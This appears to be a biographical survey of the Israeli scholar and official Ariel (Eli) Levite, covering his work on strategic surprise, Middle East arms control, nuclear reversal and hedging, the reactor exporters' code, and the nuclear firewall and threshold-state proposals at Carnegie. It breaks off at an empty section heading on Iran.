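# Ariel (Eli) Levite: a career from Israeli defense and atomic energy posts to nuclear, cyber and AI policy at Carnegie

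## Education, early scholarship and defense posts, to 2000

Ariel (Eli) Levite is an Israeli political scientist and former official who has worked since 2008 at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. He became known for his work on nuclear weapons and later took up cyber security, cloud computing and AI. Before Carnegie he held posts in Israel's defense ministry, its National Security Council and its Atomic Energy Commission. As both a scholar and an official, he has faced a problem that matters to debates about technologies that can do enormous harm. Governments want the benefits of these technologies, and they have to judge what their rivals mean to do with them from evidence that is rarely conclusive.

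The Israel Atomic Energy Commission (IAEC) is the Israeli government body responsible for nuclear affairs. Its initials are easily confused with those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, the intergovernmental agency that inspects civilian nuclear programs and promotes peaceful nuclear technology. In the 1990s, Israel's defense ministry ran the military's affairs and also led the country's regional arms control diplomacy, which is the foreign ministry's job in most countries. The National Security Council, which advises the prime minister, was created only in 1999.

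Most countries belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, which limits nuclear weapons to five recognized states and commits the other members to do without them. Israel has not joined. It follows a policy of nuclear opacity, neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. Outsiders generally assume that it does, and an agency report in The Express Tribune (2016) described Israel as "believed to be the Middle East's sole if undeclared nuclear power". The treaty is hard to police in large part because some technology is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes. Uranium enrichment is the standard example, since the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel, at a few percent of the fissile isotope, and weapons material, at about 90 percent.

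### Training and the Jaffee Center

Levite took a BA at Tel Aviv University and an MA and PhD at Cornell, according to his Carnegie Endowment staff biography, *Ariel (Eli) Levite*. The doctorate was in government, but none of his institutional biographies gives its date or dissertation topic. He was 72 when he gave Calcalist the March 2026 interview *Iran may decide*, so he was born in 1953 or 1954. He spent five years at Tel Aviv University's Jaffee Center for Strategic Studies, now the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), as a senior research associate and head of its project on Israeli security. He also taught security studies and political science at Tel Aviv, Cornell and the University of California, Davis.

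Neither Carnegie nor Harvard's Belfer Center, where Levite is also a fellow, says when he entered government. Carnegie places his years at the Jaffee Center before his government service. *Ariel E. Levite*, the Belfer Center's profile, credits him with 25 years in the Israeli civil service before Carnegie, which implies that he started in the early 1980s. Yet his books of 1987 and 1989 look like the work of a full-time researcher, and the second came out in the Jaffee Center's own series.

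### Can good warning prevent a surprise?

Levite's first book joined a debate that Roberta Wohlstetter began in 1962 with her study of Pearl Harbor. She found that the signs of a Japanese attack had been lost among irrelevant and misleading information. Later studies of the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973 went further, concluding that people had misread reliable warnings. By the 1980s, most specialists blamed failures to anticipate attacks on psychology and bureaucracy rather than a shortage of information.

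Levite dissented in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987). He defined surprise from the victim's perspective, as a state's sudden realization that it has been acting on a mistaken picture of the threats it faces, because it failed to predict a severe and immediate threat to its vital interests, failed to prepare for it, or both. Avner Barnea compares this definition with those of other scholars in INSS's *Strategic Surprise* (2025). The two failures can occur separately, since a government can foresee an attack and still have no forces in place, or fail to foresee one but have forces in place that limit the damage.

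Levite used Pearl Harbor and Midway as his cases. In December 1941 Japan surprised the American fleet at anchor in Pearl Harbor. Six months later, American codebreakers had worked out enough of Japan's plan for Midway that the US Navy was waiting. Including Midway let him compare a failure with a success, which a study of disasters alone cannot do. A historian who knows that an attack came will find signals of it everywhere, but cannot tell whether they would have been enough for someone who did not know. If the evidence before Pearl Harbor was much thinner than the evidence before Midway, the Americans of 1941 may have lacked information more than judgment.

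Richard Betts, an American political scientist, had argued since the 1970s that intelligence failures are inevitable, and that in the best-known cases the worst mistakes came mostly from the leaders who received the intelligence and seldom from the people who collected it. He reviewed the book in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (Betts 1989), published in *International Studies Quarterly*, and Levite replied in the same issue. Betts's view implies that better collection gives only modest protection, since leaders can explain away good evidence as easily as bad. Levite thought the quality of the evidence was itself a large part of the explanation for such failures, which means that spending on agents and codebreaking may well prevent a disaster.

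Midway is open to objection as a case because the two countries were already at war, so Washington knew Japan would attack and needed to learn only where and when. The historian Azar Gat, whose argument Barnea was answering, defines strategic surprise as surprise at the beginning of a war, which excludes Midway. Levite's definition includes it, but the objection still has force because persuading a government at peace is often the hardest part of warning. Later work nonetheless supports his main point. Erik Dahl made the same comparison in his 2013 book on surprise attack and, according to a review from Air University Press, found that the Americans lacked specific tactical intelligence before Pearl Harbor but had it before Midway. Dahl also found that decision makers had become more willing to listen, which partly supports Betts's side of the argument.

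After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Levite returned to the subject in *How Was Israel Caught Off-Guard?* (Levite 2024). He complained that many studies of surprise still had no benchmark for the quality of warning and still confused the failure to warn with the failure to prepare. Israel had failed in both ways. Its intelligence chiefs saw Hamas rehearsing but took the rehearsals for exercises, confident that they would get concrete warning before any large attack. The army, trusting in deterrence and a billion-dollar fence, had taken back rifles from emergency teams in border communities and moved troops to the West Bank. Levite advised governments never to substitute prediction for preparedness. This is gloomier about intelligence than the Midway case might suggest, but the two are consistent, because no defense plan should depend on warning as good as Midway's if such warning is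 rare.

Barnea objected that an army ready for anything would be ruinously expensive for Israel, which relies on calling up reserves. Gat replied that he wanted only enough readiness to avert a catastrophe. He pointed to 1973, when partial warning led Israel to raise its tank force on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177. Although the analysts had misjudged Syria's intentions, the extra hundred tanks helped save the Golan.

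### The case against attacking first

Levite's second book, *Offense and Defense in Israeli Military Doctrine* (1989), moved from warning to what an army should do once war comes. Israel had long described its strategy as defensive because it sought to protect what it had, but it fought offensively, carrying the war onto enemy territory at once and striking first if need be. Levite held that Israel had adopted this doctrine for sound reasons and not by copying a foreign army. A small country with no room to retreat and an army of reservists could not sustain long wars on its own soil.

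By the 1980s, Levite thought Israel's military doctrine needed revision, and he looked for changes that would make the army better at preventing and ending wars. On the Golan, for example, Syrian forces held well-prepared positions that Israel could assault only with heavy losses. If the Syrians attacked first, they would have to leave those positions and advance into Israeli defenses. Levite therefore saw such an attack as a desirable opening to an Israeli counteroffensive. A doctrine that does not depend on striking first also makes a crisis somewhat less dangerous, because the state is under less pressure to do so.

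He was writing during a dispute within the Israeli defense establishment that Adamski, in *The Israeli Revolution in Military Affairs*, describes as one between "traditionalists" and "reformers". Traditionalists wanted large armored formations and a swift offensive, and feared that a defensive doctrine would weaken deterrence by showing the enemy that Israel did not intend to invade. The 1973 war, which had discredited static defense, also strengthened their case. The reformers proposed to wear down an attacking army with precision weapons fired from a distance before maneuvering against what was left. Levite's Golan argument has much in common with theirs. Yitzhak Rabin, then defense minister, compromised by buying the new weapons without changing the doctrine.

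Barak, Sheniak and Shapira (2020) found that Israel's mix of offense and defense had moved toward defense in recent decades, especially since the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired some forty missiles at Israel and the government chose not to retaliate. The shift partly vindicates the reformers, although the missile threat contributed more to it than any book did.

Levite also collaborated on three books in these years. *Foreign Military Intervention* (1992), which he edited with Bruce Jentleson and Larry Berman, compared how outside powers enter other countries' wars, stay in them and get out. *Deterrence in the Middle East* (1993), which he edited with Aharon Klieman, compared theories of deterrence with the region's experience. In *Israel's Nuclear Image* (1994), he and Emily Landau examined how Arab observers saw Israel's nuclear posture, a policy that depends on what others believe without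 being told.

### Arms control at the defense ministry

At the defense ministry, Levite headed the Bureau of International Security and Arms Control, a post that Carnegie equates with an assistant secretary's. Calcalist calls him head of the ministry's "Strategic Division", apparently the same job. His published biographies do not give his dates in the post or describe the bureau's daily work, but his part in one negotiation is well documented.

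After the Madrid peace conference of October 1991, Israel and its neighbors held bilateral talks alongside five multilateral working groups. The working group on Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS) met from 1992 to 1995. Landau (2012), in *The ACRS Experience and Its Relevance to the WMDFZ Conference*, called it the only regional arms control negotiation the Middle East had had. In an oral history, *Interview with Ariel Levite* (Notte 2020), Levite told the researcher Hanna Notte that he sat on the committee of ministries that made Israeli policy, coordinated the team under defense ministry director general David Ivry, and led the delegation to some of the technical meetings. He said he occasionally went with Ivry to brief the prime minister.

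Israel had plenty of experience with disarmament debates at the United Nations but none with arms control, which tries to make war less likely while the weapons remain. A small group from the military, intelligence and other security bodies, including Levite, spent about two months working out a strategy. They expected Arab states to be in the majority and Egypt to use the talks to strip Israel of its nuclear capability and its most advanced conventional weapons. The rule that every decision needed consensus reassured them somewhat. Levite recalled that the Americans even varied the name of the talks, using "regional security and arms control" with the Israelis and reversing the order with the Egyptians.

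Ivry explained the Israeli reasoning in *Interview with David Ivry* (Notte, 2020). A worldwide treaty such as the NPT gives Israel little protection if even one hostile neighbor stays outside it or breaks it, and Iran, Iraq and Syria were all absent from ACRS. Israel therefore wanted smaller steps first and then, after peace, a regional agreement covering every country. Egypt wanted to deal with the nuclear question early. That position was also logical, since a neighbor that already has recognition and military contacts has little reason to bargain over its arsenal.

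The negotiators divided the work into two "baskets". The conceptual basket covered long-term aims, including the nuclear dispute, and made little headway. The parties got much further on the operational basket, which covered practical measures for avoiding accidents and misunderstandings. The Dutch offered to extend a European military communications network to the region, which amounted to one computer in each country and a protocol for using it. The Canadians explained rules for preventing incidents at sea to the delegates. Even these small steps could frighten governments. Some Arab officials associated them with the Helsinki process, the East-West security talks that they blamed for helping to bring down the Soviet bloc, and the Saudis decided to attend without really participating. Levite recalled that when the Israelis proposed more openness about military forces, Egyptian generals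 protested that Israel wanted "to see them in their underwear".

Levite gave two reasons for the collapse. When the operational basket progressed faster than the other, Egypt insisted that the two move together, and the talks lost momentum as a result. The United States, which in practice ran the process, also lost interest in the multilateral groups once it no longer thought they helped the bilateral ones. Ivry put more weight on the failure to agree about weapons of mass destruction. Both men were speaking 25 years later and from the Israeli side, which may have shaped their account of Egyptian motives.

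There is much less evidence of Levite's involvement in the global treaties of the 1990s. Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but has ratified neither. At a 1999 conference on the test ban, the Government of Israel (1999) said it had taken an active part in the Geneva negotiations, on both conceptual and technical matters. Levite's biographies don't mention him taking part in the negotiations for either treaty. He spoke for Israel on the test ban in Vienna in September 2003 (Levite, 2003), but by then he was at the IAEC.

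### The National Security Council

Israel set up its National Security Council in 1999, with Ivry as its first head. Calcalist names Levite as one of the founders and as deputy national security adviser for defense policy. The OECD's speaker profile, *Ariel Levite*, places this post after his time at the arms control bureau. The public record does not show what he did to help found the council or what advice he gave there, and no biography dates the appointment. He cannot have served long before September 2000, when he began a two-year sabbatical at Stanford.

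## Stanford and the Israel Atomic Energy Commission, 2000 to 2007

Levite was deputy national security adviser in 1999 and 2000, according to the University of Toronto's Munk School, the only institution publishing his biography that dates the post. He began his sabbatical at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) in September 2000. There he studied how Western countries should use military force and why so few countries have built nuclear weapons. His articles on both subjects came out in the winter of 2002–2003, after he had moved to the IAEC.

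### The Discriminate Force Project

Levite led CISAC's Discriminate Force Project with Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, an American national security scholar. She had worked at the Pentagon in the mid-1990s on removing Soviet nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. She was later deputy secretary of the Department of Energy, which builds and maintains American nuclear warheads, from 2014 to 2017, and President Biden's homeland security adviser from 2021 to 2025.

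In *The Case for Discriminate Force*, Levite and Sherwood-Randall (2002) used "discriminate force" to mean military power that a government uses selectively, with more care over both its aims and its methods. They described Western governments as overwhelmingly strong but increasingly constrained, because globalization, the growing visibility of the battlefield and changing values at home all made it harder to use so much power. In their view, hostile states and groups threatened Western interests despite this strength, and some even seemed to draw inspiration from it.

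They still thought force was essential. They argued that diplomacy meant to prevent a war often fails without a credible threat, and that deterrence works less well against terrorists. Sanctions and other nonmilitary pressure, they wrote, often fail or work so slowly that more people die in the meantime. Their example was the former Yugoslavia. In Bosnia, Western governments relied mainly on mediation, sanctions and peacekeepers from 1992 until NATO's bombing campaign of 1995, and about 100,000 people died in the war.

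The case for selective force rests partly on credibility. An enemy has little reason to fear a threat that a democratic government could not bring itself to carry out, so a smaller option may deter better than a devastating one. Accurate bombs alone do not provide that option, and Levite and Sherwood-Randall complained that military doctrine and the make-up of Western forces had been slow to change.

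Selective force also requires knowing what the target is. In May 1999 an American aircraft hit its assigned target in Belgrade, but the building was the Chinese embassy, which planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. Better weapons cannot correct such mistakes. Governments may also use force more often if it seems to carry little risk and do little harm.

### Why so few countries built the bomb

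In the 1960s, forecasters expected dozens of countries to acquire nuclear weapons. Nine have them today, counting Israel. In *Never Say Never Again* (Levite 2002–2003), published in *International Security*, Levite argued that scholars had paid too little attention to the countries that began pursuing nuclear weapons and then reversed course or stopped before acquiring them.

He used the term "nuclear reversal" for a government's decision to slow or stop an officially sanctioned nuclear weapons program. The government does not have to give up its nuclear ambitions for good. One that slows its program but keeps the laboratories open has still reversed course, and a later government can start again, which explains the article's title.

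Levite describes nuclear hedging as a strategy between pursuing the bomb and rolling back a weapons program. A hedging state keeps, or at least appears to keep, a workable option to acquire nuclear weapons fairly quickly with its own technology, within several weeks to a few years. It can do this without deciding to build one. Its nuclear plants can serve a civilian energy program while neighboring states recognize that the same plants could produce material for weapons.

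Levite found the number of documented reversals surprisingly large, though the total depends on what counts as a reversal. A later Carnegie Endowment report lists 22 countries that have given up weapons or programs since the 1960s. They include Sweden, Brazil and South Korea, but also Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons and had no program of their own to reverse. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) estimate that about thirty states explored acquiring nuclear weapons, or the ability to make them, between the 1950s and the 1980s.

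Including the countries that turned back also changes the explanation. Looking only at the slowly growing number of states with the bomb may suggest that insecure states sooner or later arm themselves because allies can desert them. In *Малоизвестная история ядерного разворота* ("The Little-Known History of Nuclear Reversal", Müller 2023), the German political scientist Harald Müller uses Levite's definition of reversal and finds that the picture is quite different once one includes every country that has done nuclear weapons work since 1945. Levite had reasoned similarly when he compared Pearl Harbor with Midway.

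### The American role

Levite gave the United States most of the credit for the small number of nuclear states. He argued that Washington had created a political climate that encouraged governments to forgo nuclear weapons or restrain the programs they had. A country allied with the United States has less need for its own bomb, and the risk of losing the alliance is a further reason not to build one.

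Levite and Dalton cite Italy as a notable case, and it shows how this worked over two decades. In 1957 and 1958, Italy discussed joint nuclear weapons work with France and West Germany, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power and ended French participation. Italy also sought a share in American weapons by accepting Jupiter nuclear missiles on its soil and supporting a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with multinational crews, which Washington dropped in the mid-1960s.

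The NPT threatened to rule out Italy's remaining option, a national bomb. Under American pressure, Italy gave the treaty qualified support and signed it in 1969, but did not ratify it until 1975. Meanwhile, it developed its own fuel cycle, the plants that make reactor fuel and process it after use. These plants served the power industry and would also have shortened the path to a weapon if conditions had ever warranted one. Ratification then bound Italy not to acquire nuclear weapons, although it kept its civilian nuclear industry and NATO's protection.

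American pressure mattered in Italy, but Washington did not always apply it. A 2024 review published by the US National Defense University Press names Pakistan among the countries whose patrons could have stopped their programs but chose not to. In Pakistan's case, the United States wanted help against the Soviets in Afghanistan.

Levite's doubts about the evidence also complicate his argument. Scholars often classify a state as seeking nuclear weapons because intelligence agencies once thought it was. Levite warned in 2002 that such data had biases, and in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (Levite 2019) he went further, writing that many estimates had been too alarmist because analysts seldom considered other reasons for activity that looked aimed at a weapon. Iraq had become an example by then. The United States invaded in March 2003 after judging that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program,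 but American inspectors then found that the program had ended in 1991. If some supposed aspirants never much wanted the bomb, there were fewer real reversals than the lists suggest, and the United States deserves less credit.

Levite concluded that buying time was the key to nonproliferation policy. A nuclear weapons program takes many years, during which a country's leaders, fears and alliances can change. But a determined government can also use that time to work toward a weapon. North Korea froze its plutonium production under a 1994 agreement with the United States, but the agreement broke down in 2002 and North Korea tested a weapon in 2006.

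### What later scholars made of hedging

The historian Francis Gavin writes in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* (Gavin 2019) that scholars once classed states simply as nuclear or non-nuclear. He credits a body of work that includes the idea of hedging with changing this, and says scholars now describe a spectrum that also includes reversal, latency and opacity.

*Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) treats hedging as one of four strategies open to states and divides it into three forms. A technical hedger builds up the basic know-how. An insurance hedger prepares for a particular danger, typically the loss of an ally's protection. A hard hedger has gone as far as it can without domestic political agreement to build a weapon. The Arms Control Association's review, *Seeking the Bomb*, quotes a description of this last position as "explicitly not now,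 but explicitly not never." The reviewer objected that Narang had explained one case by a lack of domestic consensus that nobody had demonstrated.

Levite's own concept has a similar weakness, because it depends on intentions that outsiders can rarely see. He and Dalton now distinguish hedging, which is deliberate, from nuclear latency, in which a country accumulates the relevant technology without planning a weapons option. They write that Japan has been able to separate plutonium since the 1970s and could probably build a weapon within months, but that there is little public evidence of active plans to keep that option. Whether Japan's plants amount to hedging or latency therefore depends on its officials' intentions, and an analyst who infers those intentions from the plants has assumed what the concept is supposed to explain.

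Scholars also disagree about whether a state can safely stay in this position. Political scientists Eleonora Mattiacci and Benjamin Jones used a statistical model that lets states move back and forth between stages of a nuclear program, and found that states with latency are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them. This counts against the hope that hedging will satisfy a worried government, but it does not show that hedging causes the later steps, since states that want weapons also have more reason to develop the technology.

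In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of his 2024 book *Influence without Arms*, Matthew Fuhrmann discusses the possible benefits of being able to build nuclear weapons without having them. A state in this position can threaten to build a bomb if an opponent goes too far, or to build one during a conflict and use it later. It can also benefit from an opponent's doubt about whether it already has one. Many scholars are skeptical of these benefits, while others think the ability to build a bomb is almost as good as an arsenal. Fuhrmann's view is between the two.

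### The Atomic Energy Commission

Levite became the IAEC's principal deputy director general for policy on September 1, 2002, according to *Nuclear Reversal Revisited Again* (2004), CISAC's notice for a talk he gave at Stanford. He held the post until 2007. Israel's prime minister chairs the commission, which runs the country's two nuclear research centers, Soreq and Dimona. Israel belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency and lets the agency inspect the reactor at Soreq but not the one at Dimona.

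None of Levite's biographies describes his duties, but his title and public appearances suggest that he dealt with arms control and nuclear diplomacy. Those appearances included his test-ban speech in Vienna and the Stanford talk on May 13, 2004, when he was due to update his article in light of events in Libya, North Korea and Iran. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the NPT in early 2003, Iran had agreed to suspend uranium enrichment that autumn, and Libya had renounced its program that December. He also contributed a chapter on proliferation to a 2007 book about the first fifty years of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

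The commission's internal work is secret, and open sources do not show what advice Levite gave there or what influence he had on its decisions. For instance, they do not show whether he was still in office when Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in Syria in September 2007, or whether he had any part in the deliberations. Even specialists have little evidence. Avner Cohen, a historian of Israel's nuclear program, warns that the core facts in one of his own accounts are "inevitably tentative and partial".

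### "Three threshold states"

Levite's best-known public statement from these years came at the Herzliya Conference, an annual meeting on Israeli security held near Tel Aviv. In a ten-minute talk on the history of nuclear weapons, he said the NPT had largely succeeded in slowing their spread, but there had been "some creeping forward, as a result of which three threshold states appeared", namely India, Pakistan and Israel. He said at the start that he was speaking for himself, not the commission.

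Levite's speech at the Herzliya Conference can be dated to January 21, 2007. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn printed the Associated Press report of it on January 23, 2007, as *Israel a nuclear state, says official*. Fox News's copy, *Israeli Atomic Energy Official Describes Country as Nuclear 'Threshold State'*, is dated January 13, 2015, eight years after Levite left the commission. Both versions say he spoke on a Sunday, and January 21 was the only Sunday of the conference, which ran until January 24.

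The Jerusalem Post reported that Levite had "admitted for the first time" that Israel was a nuclear threshold state. The term usually means a state that could build a nuclear weapon quickly but has not done so. The newspaper's *Israel is a nuclear threshold state* defined it more loosely as a state that has the potential to develop nuclear weapons and has not officially announced it, which could include a state with a secret arsenal.

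Strictly speaking, Levite did not breach Israel's policy of opacity. He was describing what he called the "second nuclear age", from 1967 to 1989, and did not mention any Israeli weapons or say what had happened since. But India and Pakistan, the other two countries on his list, had both gone on to test and declare nuclear weapons, so listeners could easily draw their own conclusion about Israel. When the Associated Press called him the next day, he said he had been talking about "world perception", meaning which countries had seemed closer to a nuclear capability at the time. He refused to say more.

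The remarks attracted attention partly because Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had seemed to include Israel among the nuclear powers in a German television interview a month earlier. In an editorial, The Jerusalem Post described Levite's words as apparently "another uncalculated slip". *Another chink in the armor of ambiguity*, a commentary in the same newspaper, described a pattern and suggested that Israel was dropping its denials because of the threat from Iran. The disclaimer before the talk and the retreat after it fit a slip, or an academic habit, better than a planned disclosure, though an official sending a deliberate signal would also have wanted to be able to deny it.

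Levite's position at the commission made the statement news, although its substance was hardly new. Levite and Dalton recount that by 1968 American intelligence thought Israel could assemble a weapon very quickly by connecting the "last wires", and *The New York Times* reported in 1970 that Washington assumed Israel had a bomb or its parts. In 2026, he and Dalton listed Israel as an early threshold case and attributed the judgment to the Americans.

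## Nuclear policy work at the Carnegie Endowment since 2008

Levite joined the Carnegie Endowment in 2008, a year after leaving the IAEC. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on policy, so his papers there give only his and his co-authors' views. By August 2026 Carnegie listed him as a senior fellow in its nuclear policy and technology programs. An earlier version of his Carnegie profile, which lists his work only up to December 2024, called him a nonresident senior fellow. He is also a senior fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, which describes Carnegie as his principal affiliation. In January 2022 he spent four weeks as a fellow at the Wilson Center in Washington, working on a project called "Rethinking Nuclear Threshold".

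Much of Levite's nuclear work at Carnegie concerns the central bargain of the NPT, under which most members forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Some of that technology would also help them build a bomb. Levite and his colleagues tried to make the bargain safer, at first through the companies that sell reactors.

### A code of conduct for reactor exporters

In October 2008 Carnegie brought the main reactor vendors together with outside experts to agree on how a responsible exporter should behave. A serious accident at one nuclear plant can hurt every company that builds them, so competitors have a reason to care about each other's customers. The Belfer Center credits Levite with leading Carnegie's research and outside consultations on nuclear energy. *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct*, Carnegie's own history of the project, credits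 Carnegie's nuclear program as a whole.

The companies finalized their text in Brussels in May 2011, two months after the Fukushima accident, and published it that September. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) announced that nine companies from Canada, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States had adopted it, including Areva, Atomstroyexport and Westinghouse. No Chinese company was among the nine, or among the twelve on Carnegie's final list, although China was building reactors in Pakistan at the time. World Nuclear News' *Reactor vendors sign up to code* nevertheless described the nine as all the current exporters.

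The code has six principles, covering safety, security, the environment and nuclear waste, compensation for accidents, nonproliferation, and ethics. Much of the *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct*, in the version that took effect in January 2015, concerns what a vendor should find out before signing a contract. The vendor should consider whether the customer's country has nuclear safety laws and a regulator, or is at least creating them, whether its industry and power grid can support the plant, and whether it has a credible plan for the spent fuel. It should also consider whether the public will have a legal right to prompt compensation by the time the first fuel arrives. The vendor has to reach "a reasonable judgment" on such points, which leaves it considerable discretion.

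On nonproliferation, vendors promise to take the needs of IAEA inspectors into account when they design plants, and to tell their own governments about any serious concern involving what they have sold. If a customer's country withdraws from the NPT, obstructs the IAEA or tests a nuclear device, the vendor consults its government and follows instructions, so the government still decides whether to cut off the customer. Vendors mainly contribute information, since their engineers may notice things that diplomats would not.

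The code is voluntary and creates no legal duty. According to *About NuPoC* (2020), hosted by the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), each company applies the principles through its own internal procedures, and the companies meet periodically to review progress. The Carnegie Endowment's *World's Leading Nuclear Power Plant Exporting Companies Hold Fourth Meeting to Review* (2013) reported that they held their fourth meeting in Toronto in September 2013. The companies also used the meetings to update the code and admit new members. The code provides for no outside audits or penalties, and a vendor that turned down a risky customer could lose the sale to a competitor that had never signed.

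Carnegie suspended the project in 2016 and gives no reason in its history of the code. In 2020 JAIF was still reporting that Toshiba's energy subsidiary, Hitachi-GE and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had committed to trying to observe the code's principles. It is unclear whether the companies kept reviewing each other's conduct without Carnegie.

### The nuclear firewall

A customer country can do extensive weapons work before it leaves the NPT or tests a bomb. The treaty forbids most members to manufacture nuclear weapons, but it is little help in spotting such work because it does not define a nuclear weapon or what counts as making one. Carnegie spent six years consulting dozens of experts and officials about how to distinguish weapons work from other nuclear activity.

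The result was *Toward a Nuclear Firewall* (Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017). Levite was one of six authors, along with George Perkovich, who later worked with him on cyber policy, and Li Bin, a Chinese physicist who had served on China's delegation to the test-ban negotiations. They proposed a "nuclear firewall" that would sort activities by color. Green activities are peaceful, and other countries should help with them. Red activities serve only weapons. Yellow activities are dual-use and present most of the difficulty.

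Dalton and colleagues looked for signs of weapons work in four areas:

- **Fuel and reactors.** Enriching uranium above 20 percent is a particularly significant sign. So is enriching uranium long before any reactor needs it, or without a plant to turn it into fuel.
- **Weapon design.** The signs include work on detonators, high explosives, neutron generators and metal shells for a bomb's core. An implosion test matters even if it uses a harmless substitute for the nuclear material.
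- **Delivery.** A country may describe a missile program as a space program. One clue is the absence of ground stations to receive signals from the satellites it is supposedly launching.
- **Military preparation.** Armed forces may train to store and maintain nuclear weapons, or write them into their operational plans. In several historical cases this began years before the weapon was ready.

Few of these signs prove much alone, so the method is to test a country's explanation for each one. Suppose a country is developing neutron generators, which can help start the chain reaction in a bomb, and says they are for surveying oil wells. An analyst would ask whether the generators' timing is more precise than oil surveying requires, and whether anyone has invested in the oil business they are meant to serve. A genuine civilian project usually has customers, licenses, insurance and published results,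 which a cover project may lack because reproducing a whole industry is expensive.

The IAEA already checks whether a country's declarations about its nuclear material are correct and complete. Dalton and colleagues added three tests to these two and called the set the "5Cs". The new tests are *compatibility*, whether an activity suits its stated purpose; *cohesion*, whether separate activities fit together as a path to a weapon; and *consistency*, whether the program as a whole resembles known peaceful ones.

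They also tried to turn the framework into an algorithm that would produce two scores. The first, "latent nuclear weapon capability", was the share of all the activities needed for a weapon that a country had worked on, regardless of its intentions. The second measured how compatible a country's activities were with its stated purposes, giving more weight to activities more useful for a weapon. Certain pairs of activities raised more concern together than the sum of their separate scores. The team built a trial version and tested it on historical cases, but lacked the resources to finish a tool that governments could use.

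The firewall would help inspectors by filling a gap in the IAEA's guide to the routes to a bomb. That guide covers only nuclear material and rates each sign as strong, medium or weak, with no way to combine several weak ones. Governments could use the firewall to decide on export licenses and to explain a refusal without revealing secret intelligence. It would also give rival powers on the UN Security Council a common basis for discussing a suspicious program. Dalton and colleagues were willing to accept some false alarms because a bad result was meant to prompt questions, not punishment.

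Dalton and colleagues were less able to resolve a conflict between openness and security. Governments are more likely to trust a test they can examine, but a cheater can study it too, so they left some details out of the published paper. The test's neutrality between countries is also debatable. They treated enrichment as commercially weak for a country with fewer than ten power reactors. That would count against Brazil, which enriches uranium but has only two. The firewall applies only to NPT members without nuclear weapons, so it does not cover Israel.

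### The work with Toby Dalton

Toby Dalton, lead author on the firewall paper, has been Levite's main recent partner on nuclear questions. He co-directs Carnegie's Nuclear Policy Program. Earlier he worked on nonproliferation at the US Department of Energy and ran its office at the American embassy in Islamabad.

*Promoting Responsible Nuclear Energy Conduct* (Levite and Dalton, 2026), published on February 26, returned to the concerns of the exporters' code, this time mainly for governments. Many countries want to expand nuclear power, and some have pledged to triple or quadruple it by 2050. The paper proposed nine principles to make such growth safer. Levite and Dalton had developed them in talks with officials in New York, with help from Romania's mission to the United Nations.

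Several principles restate existing commitments. Countries would help newcomers use nuclear energy safely, follow the international conventions and work more closely with the IAEA, while plant operators would remain liable for damage. Companies would alert the authorities if customers used their technology in unusual ways, as set out in the exporters' code. Other principles go further. Governments would treat nuclear power plants as "militarily untouchable", a response to Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian plant. Anyone using nuclear technology in ships, in space or for permitted military purposes would accept extra obligations. Countries with nuclear weapons would reaffirm their commitment to work toward disarmament.

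Levite and Dalton thought governments would find the nine principles easier to accept as a package than one by one, since each government would get something it wanted. They suggested adopting the package at a prominent political gathering such as the UN General Assembly, the G20 or an NPT review conference. The package does not say what should happen to a government that breaks its commitments, which was also the weak point of the exporters' code.

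Their longer paper, *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, followed on July 9, 2026. It defines a threshold state as one that could acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to do so. Levite and Dalton regard the threshold as the most advanced form of hedging. A state passes it once it has made the core and other components of a weapon, even if it has not assembled them.

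Analysts usually measure how close a country is to a bomb by how quickly it could produce enough uranium or plutonium. Levite and Dalton think this can mislead, because a weapon takes more than its core. They therefore look at nuclear material, the design and assembly of a warhead, a missile or aircraft to carry it, military preparations, and a political strategy for using the option. A country that has a warhead design and a missile but lacks the uranium could, once it obtains the material, have a deliverable weapon sooner than a country with plenty of uranium and no warhead design.

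Stopping just short of building a nuclear weapon can appeal to a government because it satisfies hawks without committing the country to a bomb, and the NPT does not clearly prohibit it. It can also bring rewards for restraint, as when Sweden's exploration of nuclear weapons in the 1950s won it American civil nuclear cooperation and a tacit promise of protection. A more aggressive government can support attacks on its neighbors while threatening to build a bomb if they hit back hard. But that threat is worthless unless others believe the country could build one, and all these advantages depend on others also trusting that it will not, because they may attack if they doubt its restraint.

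The threshold also puts the IAEA in an awkward position, because its routine inspections cover nuclear material and it has no general mandate to investigate warhead design or military preparations. A government can use the inspectors' reports to advertise how much enriched uranium it has accumulated while claiming to follow the rules.

Levite and Dalton consider a ban on threshold status infeasible and recommend making it more burdensome and more transparent. They want the IAEA to use its existing powers more assertively, including special inspections, and to adopt the firewall's three extra tests. They also propose a standing body under the Security Council to investigate suspected weapons work that ordinary inspections do not cover. Countries would have to show a commercial need for large-scale production of nuclear material, and would accept special monitoring if they enriched uranium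 above 20 percent or separated plutonium. Levite and Dalton acknowledge that the timing is bad, because countries without nuclear weapons resent new restrictions while disarmament is stalled, and the major powers whose cooperation the proposals require are competing with each other.

### Iran

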